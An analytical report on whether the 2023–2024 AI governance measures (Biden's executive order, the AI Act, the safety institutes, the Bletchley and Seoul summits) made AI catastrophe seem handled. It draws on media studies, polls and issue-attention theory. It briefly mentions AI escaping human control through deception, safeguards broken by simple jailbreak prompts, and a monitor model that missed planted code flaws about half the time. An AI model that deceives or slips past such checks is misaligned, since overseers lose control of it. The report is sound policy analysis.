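# Did the EU AI Act and the Biden executive order make AI risk seem handled?

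## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a very large catastrophe, up to human extinction. For a long time, only a fairly small circle of researchers and philosophers paid it much attention. In 2023 it became front-page news and a subject of debate in parliaments, and governments soon adopted their first large measures on advanced AI. US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. That November, at the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, the United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force that August. In this report, "the landmark measures" are the order, the institutes, the Act and the texts that governments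 agreed at the two summits.

By the end of 2024, many commentators had noticed that people were talking much less about AI catastrophe. One explanation is that people saw governments act on AI, assumed someone responsible was now handling the problem, and turned to other things. This is easier to believe than to check, since interest in a subject can fall for many reasons and "interest" can mean several things.

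### The surge of 2023

Public alarm began within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, starting with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. A week later, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The count eventually passed 31,000.

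The same letter also made a longer list of more ordinary requests, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Signatories who cared mainly about this list could count several requests as met, at least in part, by the landmark measures. But those who cared mainly about the pause had no reason to feel satisfied, because none of the measures halted a training run.

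On 30 May a second, much shorter text appeared, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces in full. In one sentence, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a preamble that they hoped a short text would open up discussion, and that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

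By then, news coverage of AI had grown a little over sixfold. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzes 5,846 articles that mention AI, published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842 (the abstract says "tenfold", which these averages do not support). Software labeled sentences by the kind of situation they describe, and the share of articles with at least one label for danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of such articles therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 380.

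But much of this alarm had little to do with extinction. Two people coded 400 of the danger sentences by hand, and both found that AI was the source of the danger about twice as often as before (64% of sentences against 35% for one coder, 67.5% against 31% for the other). Ryazanov and his colleagues trace the shift first to particular misuses, such as fraud and abuse, and then to broad, unspecified threats. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs a wide range of tasks as well as people do, stayed at about 1.9% of the total (15 articles before the release, 100 after). That is a crude proxy, since a journalist can write about extinction without using the term. Still, it suggests that worried stories about AI should not all be counted as stories about AI risk. If worried stories later became rarer, part of the decline may have been in coverage of other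 problems, such as exam cheating.

The articles in this collection stop on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement and five months before Biden's order. They give some idea of how high interest was before the order, but they cannot show whether it fell afterwards.

### Four links

Stated with some care, the claim is that the landmark measures made AI risk seem handled, and that people lost urgency about it as a result. For that to be true, four things have to be true together:

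1. Attention to AI risk, or urgency about it, fell.
2. It fell after the measures.
3. People believed that the measures dealt with the problem.
4. That belief caused the fall.

The claim that interest in AI risk fell needs evidence, because interest was so high in spring 2023 that almost any later month would look like a decline. A fair comparison would also include the years before ChatGPT, since interest could drop by half from its peak and still be far above its 2022 level.

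Timing is hard to use as evidence because the landmark measures span ten months, and drafts, leaks and speeches preceded each of them. Anyone who looks at a curve first and then picks the relevant measure will probably find a match. A decline that began before October 2023 would be evidence against the claim, because a measure that nobody had yet adopted could hardly have reassured people unless they were already counting on it, which would need separate evidence.

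The claim is that the AI Act and the executive order produced perceived resolution, the belief that an issue no longer needs one's attention because a responsible body is dealing with it. For this to hold, people would have had to hear of the measures and think them adequate, or at least adequate enough to stop following the issue. The official message could have reassured people or left them uneasy. *Biden signs AI order but stresses need for legislation* (Washington Technology, 2023) reported that Biden called his order the most significant action on AI safety that any government had ever taken, but also that the White House wanted Congress to do more. Three months later, *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* (Turner Lee and Malamud, 2024) pointed out that all national action on AI regulation in the United States had so far come from the executive branch, and that without Congress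 it might prove unenforceable and even temporary.

The claim also requires that believing AI risk was handled caused people to lose urgency. If it did, people who held that belief should have lost more urgency than people who saw the same news and did not hold it. The measures could also have reduced attention without reassuring anyone. Once a summit is over and a president has signed his order, reporters have fewer events to write about, and advocates may be busy with the details of implementation. In that case the measures would have caused the decline, but the claim would still be false because the decline did not depend on anyone thinking the problem was handled.

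If each of the four links has a 70% chance of being true, given the links before it, the whole chain has only about a 24% chance. The weaker claim that the belief accounts for part of the fall among some people is much easier to defend.

### Attention, concern, urgency and demand for policy

So far "attention or urgency" has stood for several things that researchers measure separately. Attention is how much people report on an issue, search for it or name it as important. Concern is how worried they say they are in surveys. Urgency is the belief that action is needed soon, which shows in the priority people give one issue over others. Demand for policy is whether they want government to do more than it does now. The extinction statement was about urgency in this sense, since its signatories asked for the risk to be among the world's top priorities.

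Suppose a nurse read about the extinction statement in 2023 and followed the subject closely that summer. A year later, she tells a pollster that she is very worried about AI, though she hasn't read an article about it since the winter. She names hospital waiting times as the country's most important problem. Asked whether government regulates AI too much or too little, she says too little. She pays less attention to AI than she did and sees it as less urgent, but she is as worried as before and still wants stricter law. Nothing in her answers suggests that she thinks the government has dealt with the risk.

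Research on climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic gives some reason to think that people like her are common. Psychologists call the idea that a new fear displaces an old one the "finite pool of worry". Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, and found little sign that their concern about the climate had diminished. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites mixed evidence on worry but some evidence that online discussion of climate change and attention to climate news fell during the pandemic. A researcher with only the attention data might have concluded that people had stopped caring.

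Polls on AI show a similar gap. In the American poll behind Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other over the year. Very few respondents believed the government had a plan for AI, and nearly four in five were concerned about that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a survey by the Annenberg center in which nearly two-thirds of respondents said government had done too little to regulate AI. Both polls concern AI in general, including jobs and energy bills, and the Annenberg figures come two years too late to establish what people thought in 2024. But the polls do show that the public can rank AI low as an issue while still being very worried about it and wanting more regulation.

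Attention can also jump while the message stays the same. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared posts by researchers who resigned from AI companies over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million within days, though Lichtenberg considers the two nearly identical. He attributes the difference to timing, particularly existing public anger about data centres, and to popular posts gaining more views because they are already popular. View counts are a rough measure, but a sixteenfold gap between two similar warnings is a reason to be cautious about inferring people's beliefs from how much they click.

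### Three audiences

"People" is also too broad. The claim could be true of one group and false of another, and testing it would require different evidence for each group.

The general public probably heard of the AI Act and the executive order only through headlines, if at all. A headline may reassure someone who would never read the text, but it may just as easily go unnoticed. For this audience, the weak step in the claim seems to be that the measures changed what people believed about AI risk. Polls and search data are the obvious evidence to check.

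What journalists cover depends on events and on what prominent people are willing to say. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, labels for people in positions of power rose from about 0.6% to 1.1% of all labels in sentences about AI. Coverage of AI risk that relies on executives and politicians can decline just because they start talking about something else. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), *The Atlantic* reported that executives who had warned of rogue AI began to say that Chinese AI was the greater security threat. An editor who relies on such executives would run fewer stories on extinction without having formed a view on whether governments had solved the problem.

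Policymakers and their funders know roughly what a measure contains, so they should not be misled by a headline. But their money and time are limited, and if someone else is working on a problem, that is a good reason to spend both elsewhere. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay Matthew Barnett wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum soon after Biden's order, follows this reasoning. Barnett took the order, the British summit and the talk of legislation in Congress as clear signs that society would address AI with something close to the diligence it deserves. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He therefore advised colleagues to work on the quality of regulation, which he expected to come anyway, and preferred cautious, expert-guided policymaking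 to blanket public advocacy.

Barnett said explicitly that he was not recommending complacency, and he worried that governments would pass bad rules in haste. His argument also rests much more on what he expected governments to do than on what they had done. He thought the problem was only partly resolved, with some parts no longer needing his community's special effort. But if enough donors and campaigners reasoned as he did, the public would have heard less about AI risk from people who were as concerned as ever.

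### Handled, lost or boring

If attention to AI risk did fall, there are several possible explanations. *Where Did All the AI Doomers Go?*, a small newsletter, asks whether people had solved AI's dangers, got bored of talking about them, or decided that existential risk was bad for business. ("Doomers" is a nickname for people who warn of AI catastrophe, and they tend to dislike it.) We can call these explanations "handled", "boring" and "lost".

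Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's newsletter from the weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, comes closest to saying plainly that the problem was handled. It says "Team Safety got a lot of what they wanted", citing as evidence that leading companies were now submitting their most powerful models to the British or American institute for testing before release. But it also gives other causes. Much of the new safety research had turned out not to be very frightening, the predicted dangerous capabilities had not arrived, and companies needed revenue and wanted to stay on good terms with the incoming administration.

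On the "lost" reading, attention fell because those who wanted caution had been beaten, which is close to the opposite of being reassured. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* appeared on 16 May 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had questioned the company's speed, left. Axios argued that people who thought it wrong to slow AI down were now in charge of the industry, and that government was "still trying to pass a building code" while the house went up. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* says the industry's more prosperous vision of AI drowned out the warnings. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Congress that regulation was essential and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the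 year by a critic of the movement, also describes a defeat, but blames the doomers for going too far in 2023.

On the "boring" reading, talk of doomsday faded as people got used to AI, which could happen without a victory or a defeat. *The Atlantic* suggested that doomsday became less compelling once the shock of ChatGPT wore off and chatbots were telling people to put glue on pizza. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalls people using AI for work, for school and to plan children's birthday parties, and no longer talking about the end of the world. This resembles the issue-attention cycle that political scientist Anthony Downs described in 1972, in which public interest in a problem rises suddenly and then fades while the problem remains largely unsolved.

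The number of news stories over time would look much the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence. If people thought the problem was handled, they should credit some public body with dealing with it and want less new regulation than before. People who thought the fight was lost should be as worried as ever and give government little credit. Bored people should hardly know what government had done, and their interest should depend on the products, falling when a chatbot is silly and rising when one is alarming. The three groups should also react differently when a government withdraws or delays a measure. People the measure had reassured should start worrying again when they hear the news, those who had given up would take it as confirmation, and bored people would probably not notice.

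## What did governments adopt, and how much of it was in force in 2024?

A government measure can calm people whether or not it does much, but people who relaxed in 2024 may have had good reason to. If officials would have stepped in before a company could release a dangerous model, a drop in urgency would hardly need explaining. This section therefore goes through the measures in order and covers what each one required and of whom, when the duty began, what the penalty was, and how easily someone could undo it.

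### The executive order, 30 October 2023

Most of Executive Order 14110's 36 pages in the Federal Register cover workers, civil rights, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI, and have little to do with catastrophe. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the order in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying mainly to government rather than to companies.

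Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is the part that matters most for AI risk. In it, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to make certain companies tell the federal government about any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train, and who held its weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy). The companies also had to describe their security against theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour.

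The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large, general model that is very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The last example in particular is close to what the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement feared. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

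Which models will have such abilities is hard to predict, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department defined a better test, the duty applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic.) For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

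A president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, and Congress had not passed one on AI. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. This let him act at once, but he imposed only a duty to inform the government. A company that found its model could help somebody build a biological weapon had to hand over the results and describe what it had done about them, but section 4.2 of the order did not stop it from releasing the model.

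The section also did not clearly require anyone to run red-team tests. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until those existed, companies had to report the results of "any" tests they had conducted related to weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication, so a company that had conducted none would have had little to report.

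Section 4.2 sets no penalty, so any punishment would have had to come from the older statute. A later president could cancel the whole order with a signature, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes, November 2023

Two days after Biden signed the order, ministers and officials from 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park. Their joint text was published in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China and the United States both accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the countries went no further than to "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about their plans. They set no duties that could later be enforced or repealed.

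On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, met several of the leading AI companies. The chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records a shared view that developers and governments should work together to test new models before and after release. The governments planned to invest in their own ability to test models, "depending on their circumstances", but again neither they nor the companies took on a binding duty.

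The most concrete result was the British AI Safety Institute. In its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government put loss of control among the first four subjects for testing, along with misuse, harm to society and weak safeguards. The government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. Ministers set it up without an act of parliament and could also have closed it or changed its job without one.

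Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that it had hired two dozen researchers and lacked the capacity to test every model companies released. So it chose models partly by how much computing power had gone into them. It relied on the companies' agreement to collaborate, and called itself "a secondary check".

The institute's early findings were not reassuring either. Users got past the safeguards on language models immediately with basic prompts, and more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. In a small experiment by Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, a weaker model checked code written by a stronger one and missed the planted flaws about half the time. That experiment was only a proof of concept, but the institute's own account in February 2024 showed that it was still working out how to test models.

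The United States also set up its institute in November 2023, and it depended on companies' goodwill in much the same way. Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies to provide information, reports and records, but neither that section nor the one on testing guidelines gave officials a right to demand access to unreleased models for government testing.

### The AI Act on its way to adoption, December 2023 to May 2024

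The EU, by contrast, passed a law that binds companies directly and carries fines, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of it does not deal with systems of that kind. Its opening recital gives its purpose as improving the internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Much of the text concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that police or border authorities use.

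Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament passed the text at first reading on 13 March 2024, in the resolution *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and the Council, where the member states vote, adopted it on 21 May. Newspapers could therefore report three times in six months that Europe had agreed on an AI law, though AI companies had no obligations under it on any of those dates.

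The rules that bear on AI risk are those for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may then try to show that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold as the technology develops.

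Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and in particular before first putting them on the market. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model and its hardware secure, and report serious incidents. These duties go well beyond reporting, since a developer that finds a serious risk must also act to reduce it. The Commission can fine developers that breach them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

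It was less certain how much of that effort would go to catastrophic risk. Recital 110 of the Act lists weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, so the drafters presumably borrowed it, which would make this the clearest case of a summit text shaping the wording of a binding law. But the same recital also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, and recitals help courts interpret a law without creating duties. The detail was to come from a code of practice that developers could follow to show that they complied, but nobody had written it by mid-2024.

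The Act is also much harder to undo than an executive order, because repealing or amending it takes votes in both Parliament and the Council. They can still postpone parts of it, as they did in 2026 with the high-risk duties, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that they did not change the starting date for the rules on general-purpose models.

### The Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024

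On the day the Council adopted the Act, the second summit opened in Seoul, and sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed a set of voluntary promises. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in one respect the strongest of the landmark measures. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Neither section 4.2 nor Bletchley included a comparable commitment.

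But each company would set its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate". It had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish them in a safety framework. Companies could change their approach later as long as they explained why in public, and the text provides no penalty for breaking a promise. When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* appeared in August 2024, only three developers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them, had published detailed policies with the main elements of the Seoul text. (METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.)

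Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises, but told Tech Monitor (2024) that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". His caution seems to have been justified. By December 2025 twelve developers had frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found them too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

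The governments at Seoul promised less than the companies did. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Government, contains a leaders' statement on international cooperation and dialogue. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, ten countries and the EU also agreed to form a network of safety institutes, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, but they had not yet agreed on what those thresholds were.

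### The Act enters into force, 1 August 2024

As Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but for companies that date mostly started the countdown to later deadlines. The original timetable in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* spreads the Act's duties over the next three years. The bans on certain uses of AI came first, in February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, with the fines for those models delayed for another year.

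| Measure | Adopted | Binding from | Risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting duty | 30 October 2023 | Order due by 28 January 2024, for models above 10^26 FLOP | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | Never | Frontier AI, including catastrophic harm |
| UK and US safety institutes | November 2023 | Never; companies choose whether to give access | For the UK: misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of control |
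| Seoul company commitments | 21 May 2024 | Never; frameworks promised by early 2025 | Severe risks, as each company defines them |
| AI Act, banned uses | 21 May 2024 | 2 February 2025 | Particular uses, such as social scoring |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Systemic risks, from weapons and loss of control to bias |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2026 or 2027, before the later postponement | Health, safety and fundamental rights |

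### One model, released in June 2024

Suppose an American company had trained a chatbot with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about what outsiders estimate GPT-4 used, and released it in the United States, Britain and the EU on 10 June 2024. What would the landmark measures have required it to do?

In the United States, it did not have to report the model. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the training run was only a fifth of the size that triggered the order's reporting duty. (A model of this size trained mainly on biological sequences would have been 200 times over the lower limit, but this one is a chatbot.)

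The company might have had to report its computers. A cluster just large enough to be reportable could do the whole training run in 200,000 seconds, a little over two days, at full capacity. Real clusters run well below that, and at an assumed 40% of capacity the run would take about six days. If the company was willing to let training take a month, it could have used a cluster about a fifth of the reportable size and had nothing to report.

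In Britain, the AI Safety Institute could ask to test a company's model, but the company could refuse. If the company agreed and the testers found something alarming, the company would still decide whether to release the model.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, promising to follow current best practice, including internal and external red-teaming. Their safety frameworks were not due until early 2025. The commitments did not cover companies that had not signed.

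In the EU, the model was at twice the Act's threshold for systemic risk, but the Act was not yet in force. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Article 111 gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. That deadline is more than three years after the model's release, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. A successor released in September 2025 would have had to comply immediately, though the Commission could not have fined anyone over it until August 2026.

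On the day of release, the company had no new legal duty concerning catastrophic risk from this model. The European duties came later, and the American reporting duty never applied to the model. The reporting duty could have covered a larger successor, but only until Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The company still had to obey existing law, such as data protection and consumer law.

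### Could a careful reader have thought the risk was covered?

By the summer of 2024, there was some real evidence for the view that AI risk was being handled well. Twenty-eight governments had signed a text about loss of control, a subject few governments had discussed at all eighteen months earlier. The threshold in the American order was above the size of GPT-4, but arguably this was deliberate, since the order covered planned training and so would have applied to the next generation of models before they existed. The EU had passed a law with large fines, and companies that plan their training runs far ahead had good reason to start preparing before August 2025. Britain had a team of testers, and sixteen companies had publicly said that there were models they would refuse to build. These measures could also support one another, since the institutes could develop tests that the European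 code of practice might later require.

However, hardly any of these measures yet compelled anyone to act. Only the executive order could by then require anything of frontier model developers, and it required them to provide information. No measure yet gave an official the power to stop a release because the model might cause a catastrophe. The companies' promises came closest to providing a way to stop one, but the companies could rewrite them. Everything else depended on tests that were still immature, as the British institute admitted. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government had written that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe", and the measures governments adopted over the next nine months did little to change that.

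The case that catastrophic risk was not covered in mid-2024 seems clearly stronger than the case that it was. Governments had begun to watch the most advanced models, and one had passed rules that might later restrain developers. A careful reader could reasonably have been more hopeful than in the spring of 2023, when almost nothing was in place. But that hope had to be based on a forecast, as Matthew Barnett's was when he advised his colleagues to expect sensible rules by 2035. It depended on the European code of practice turning out well, on companies keeping their promises, and on the next American president, due to be elected in November, leaving the order in place.

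## How could adopting a law lower public urgency?

Hardly anyone outside government, the AI industry and law firms read Executive Order 14110 or the AI Act. If the measures lowered the public's sense of urgency, they must have done so through headlines, what people assumed about them, or what reporters and politicians did next. Political scientists have several theories of how this might happen, most of them developed to explain business or environmental regulation. In some of these theories, urgency could fall even if nobody believed that the government had dealt with the problem.

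### Downs and the fading of interest

The best-known theory comes from Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He took the recent wave of American interest in the environment as his example, but thought that most important domestic problems go through the same five stages:

1. Before the public discovers the problem, conditions may be very bad, but only some experts or interest groups are alarmed.
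2. Dramatic events bring "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are frightened, but also confident that society can do something effective fairly soon.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit others or themselves. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
4. Intense interest gradually declines.
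5. The issue settles into a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals, usually at a higher level than before its discovery.

AI risk fits easily into this scheme. A small circle of researchers worried about it for years. Then ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 alarmed the wider public, and people later realized that a pause would cost companies a lot of money and might deprive users of a product they liked.

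Downs gives several reasons for the decline. Once people see how difficult and costly a solution would be, some get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and suppress thoughts of it, and some get bored. Most feel a combination of these. Meanwhile, a newer issue is usually reaching the stage of alarmed discovery, and it attracts more attention because it is novel.

In Downs's cycle, people are confident of a solution while interest is rising, which he attributes partly to the pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem can be solved. Interest falls as that confidence wears off. His account of the decline never mentions a belief that the problem has been solved or is in good hands, so citing him to show that the landmark measures made AI risk seem handled gets his argument nearly backwards. The discouraged people he describes fit the explanation that the doomers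 lost, and the bored people fit the explanation that the subject became boring.

If a government passes a law during the period of euphoria in Downs's issue-attention cycle, some people may conclude that the problem is solved before they learn what solving it would require. This addition is compatible with Downs's five stages, but it needs its own evidence.

### Is AI risk the right kind of problem?

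Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. He wrote that the problems that go through it generally have three characteristics, at least to some degree.

One of Downs's conditions is that a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. AI risk doesn't literally meet this condition, because nobody had suffered an AI catastrophe by 2024, and one that killed everyone would leave no fortunate majority. But Downs's reason for the condition is that people who don't suffer directly from a problem won't keep paying attention to it. That applies even more strongly to AI risk than to poverty, because poor people are at least reminded of poverty every day.

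Another is that the problem arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI risk fits this description well, because the companies that build the most capable models are rich and influential, and many people who might worry about those models also use them for work or homework.

The last condition is that the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or no longer has them. Human extinction is about as dramatic as a subject can be, but AI risk can still meet this condition if there are few events for people to watch. In Downs's own example, Americans paid attention to racial problems in big cities when television showed riots every night, and much less once the riots stopped or the cameras left. In 2023, famous people gave startling warnings about AI risk, but such warnings become less startling with repetition. The excitement can also come back, as the response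 to Jacob Coxon's resignation post showed in 2026.

AI risk is therefore a fairly good candidate for the cycle, and attention to it would probably have declined after 2023 even if governments had adopted nothing. But Downs allows each stage to last any length of time, so almost any rise and fall will fit, and he gives no way to work out how large a decline the cycle alone would have produced.

### Governments tend to act near the peak

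*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs does not make clear whether the government acts before public interest fades, a gap that matters a good deal for AI. People often discover what a policy costs only after a legislature has passed it and officials have tried to carry it out. By then, the early surge of interest has already produced agencies and programmes, which remain after the public loses interest.

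To see what governments do, they used the official manual of the US federal government to count each time the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted the 2,071 changes by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak. For instance, two-thirds of the changes in environmental organisations came in the 1970s.

Activity declined after the peak but did not return to its earlier level. Peters and Hogwood report that, in the policy areas where they could make the comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The five areas they name are defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation.

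The 66% figure is rough. Their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" runs to the middle of 1982, which makes the later period look busier. Once we allow for this, transportation had about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade and 1.8 a year after it. Their table also puts the peak for education in the 1970s, which leaves no later decade to compare. Defence and welfare still show a clear increase, so the general pattern probably holds.

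This measures government activity, so it can't show whether the public stayed interested. It suggests a law can keep officials' attention on an issue after most people have stopped following it. The pattern may differ between countries. Green-Pedersen and Wolfe (2010), who compared environmental policy in the United States and Denmark, argue that American politics may take up new issues faster, but that European parliamentary systems are more likely to institutionalise attention once they take an issue up. If the same holds for AI, the AI Act should occupy European politicians for longer than an executive order occupies American ones.

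Peters and Hogwood also compared their peaks in government activity with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of the twelve policy areas that respondents mentioned, government activity peaked in the same decade as public attention, and in four it peaked in the decade after. Social welfare was the only area where government activity peaked first.

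If governments usually act when public attention is at or just past its peak, attention will usually fall afterward even if the law has no effect on it. Similarly, people tend to take cold medicine when their cold is at its worst, and they usually feel better a few days later whether or not the medicine works. Biden signed his order five months after the statement on extinction, which seems to fit this pattern, although we can't tell from data by decade whether a delay of months is typical. A fall in attention after October 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the measures caused it.

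### Edelman and symbolic reassurance

The political scientist Murray Edelman came closest to claiming that a law can make a problem seem handled. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he asked why groups with an interest in a policy so often stay quiet about it. They may be indifferent, they may think it futile to press for change, or they may be satisfied. These reasons correspond to "boring", "lost" and "handled", the three explanations for the silence about AI catastrophe. Edelman concentrated on satisfaction, and argued that people can get it from symbols that a threat is under control as well as from material benefits.

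Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, gives electricity prices as an example. If private companies raised their rates whenever they liked, customers would protest and demand regulation or public ownership. When a state commission approves the same increases, customers believe somebody is looking after them, and few complain.

According to Edelman, this kind of reassurance works best where people are anxious and the facts are ambiguous. Consumers worry about high prices but can rarely tell which price ceilings protect them and which exploit them, so they are eager to believe that a well-publicised regulator does its job. People in a poor neighbourhood who want a traffic light know whether they have one, so a speech won't persuade them otherwise. Edelman says civil rights laws likewise reassured affluent liberals but not a black man whom the police had beaten and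 arrested on false charges.

He applies the idea to ecological catastrophe too. He writes that when a legislature passes laws against pollution, worried people feel reassured and have "a sense of victory", though it is usually far from clear that there is the money or the will to enforce them.

AI risk in 2024 seems close to ideal for symbolic reassurance. Voters could not observe whether the AI Act had made a catastrophe less likely, and experts disagreed about how likely one was before the Act. When the Act entered into force, its duties for the most capable models were still a year away, but a headline about the law might not have mentioned that. And since nobody had experienced an AI catastrophe, nobody was in the position of the man in the police cell, whose own experience would contradict the headline. Researchers who knew what the models could do were probably the hardest to reassure.

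Officials can lower public urgency without deceiving anyone. Edelman thought that the most powerful political symbols come from people who believe in them. A minister at Bletchley Park could have been sincere about the risk and still given television viewers the impression that it was under control.

One problem with applying the theory to AI is that Edelman has much better evidence that regulation often failed to protect people than that it made them feel protected. He can cite decades of studies by economists and political scientists for the failures, but for the feeling he relies mostly on examples and on surveys in which presidents became more popular after dramatic acts, whether or not the acts succeeded. Approval of a president after the Bay of Pigs invasion does not show that Americans had stopped worrying about Cuba. The more recent *Symbolic Policy* studies how leaders reassured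 people during the Covid-19 crisis of 2020 and after the 2015 terrorist attacks in France, but the whole public knew about those emergencies, which is not true of a vote in the Council of the EU.

Governments can also alarm people, as Edelman stressed. Someone who had dismissed AI catastrophe as science fiction might well have started to worry when they learned from the Bletchley Declaration that the American and Chinese governments took it seriously. It would take surveys to tell whether the summit calmed more people than it frightened.

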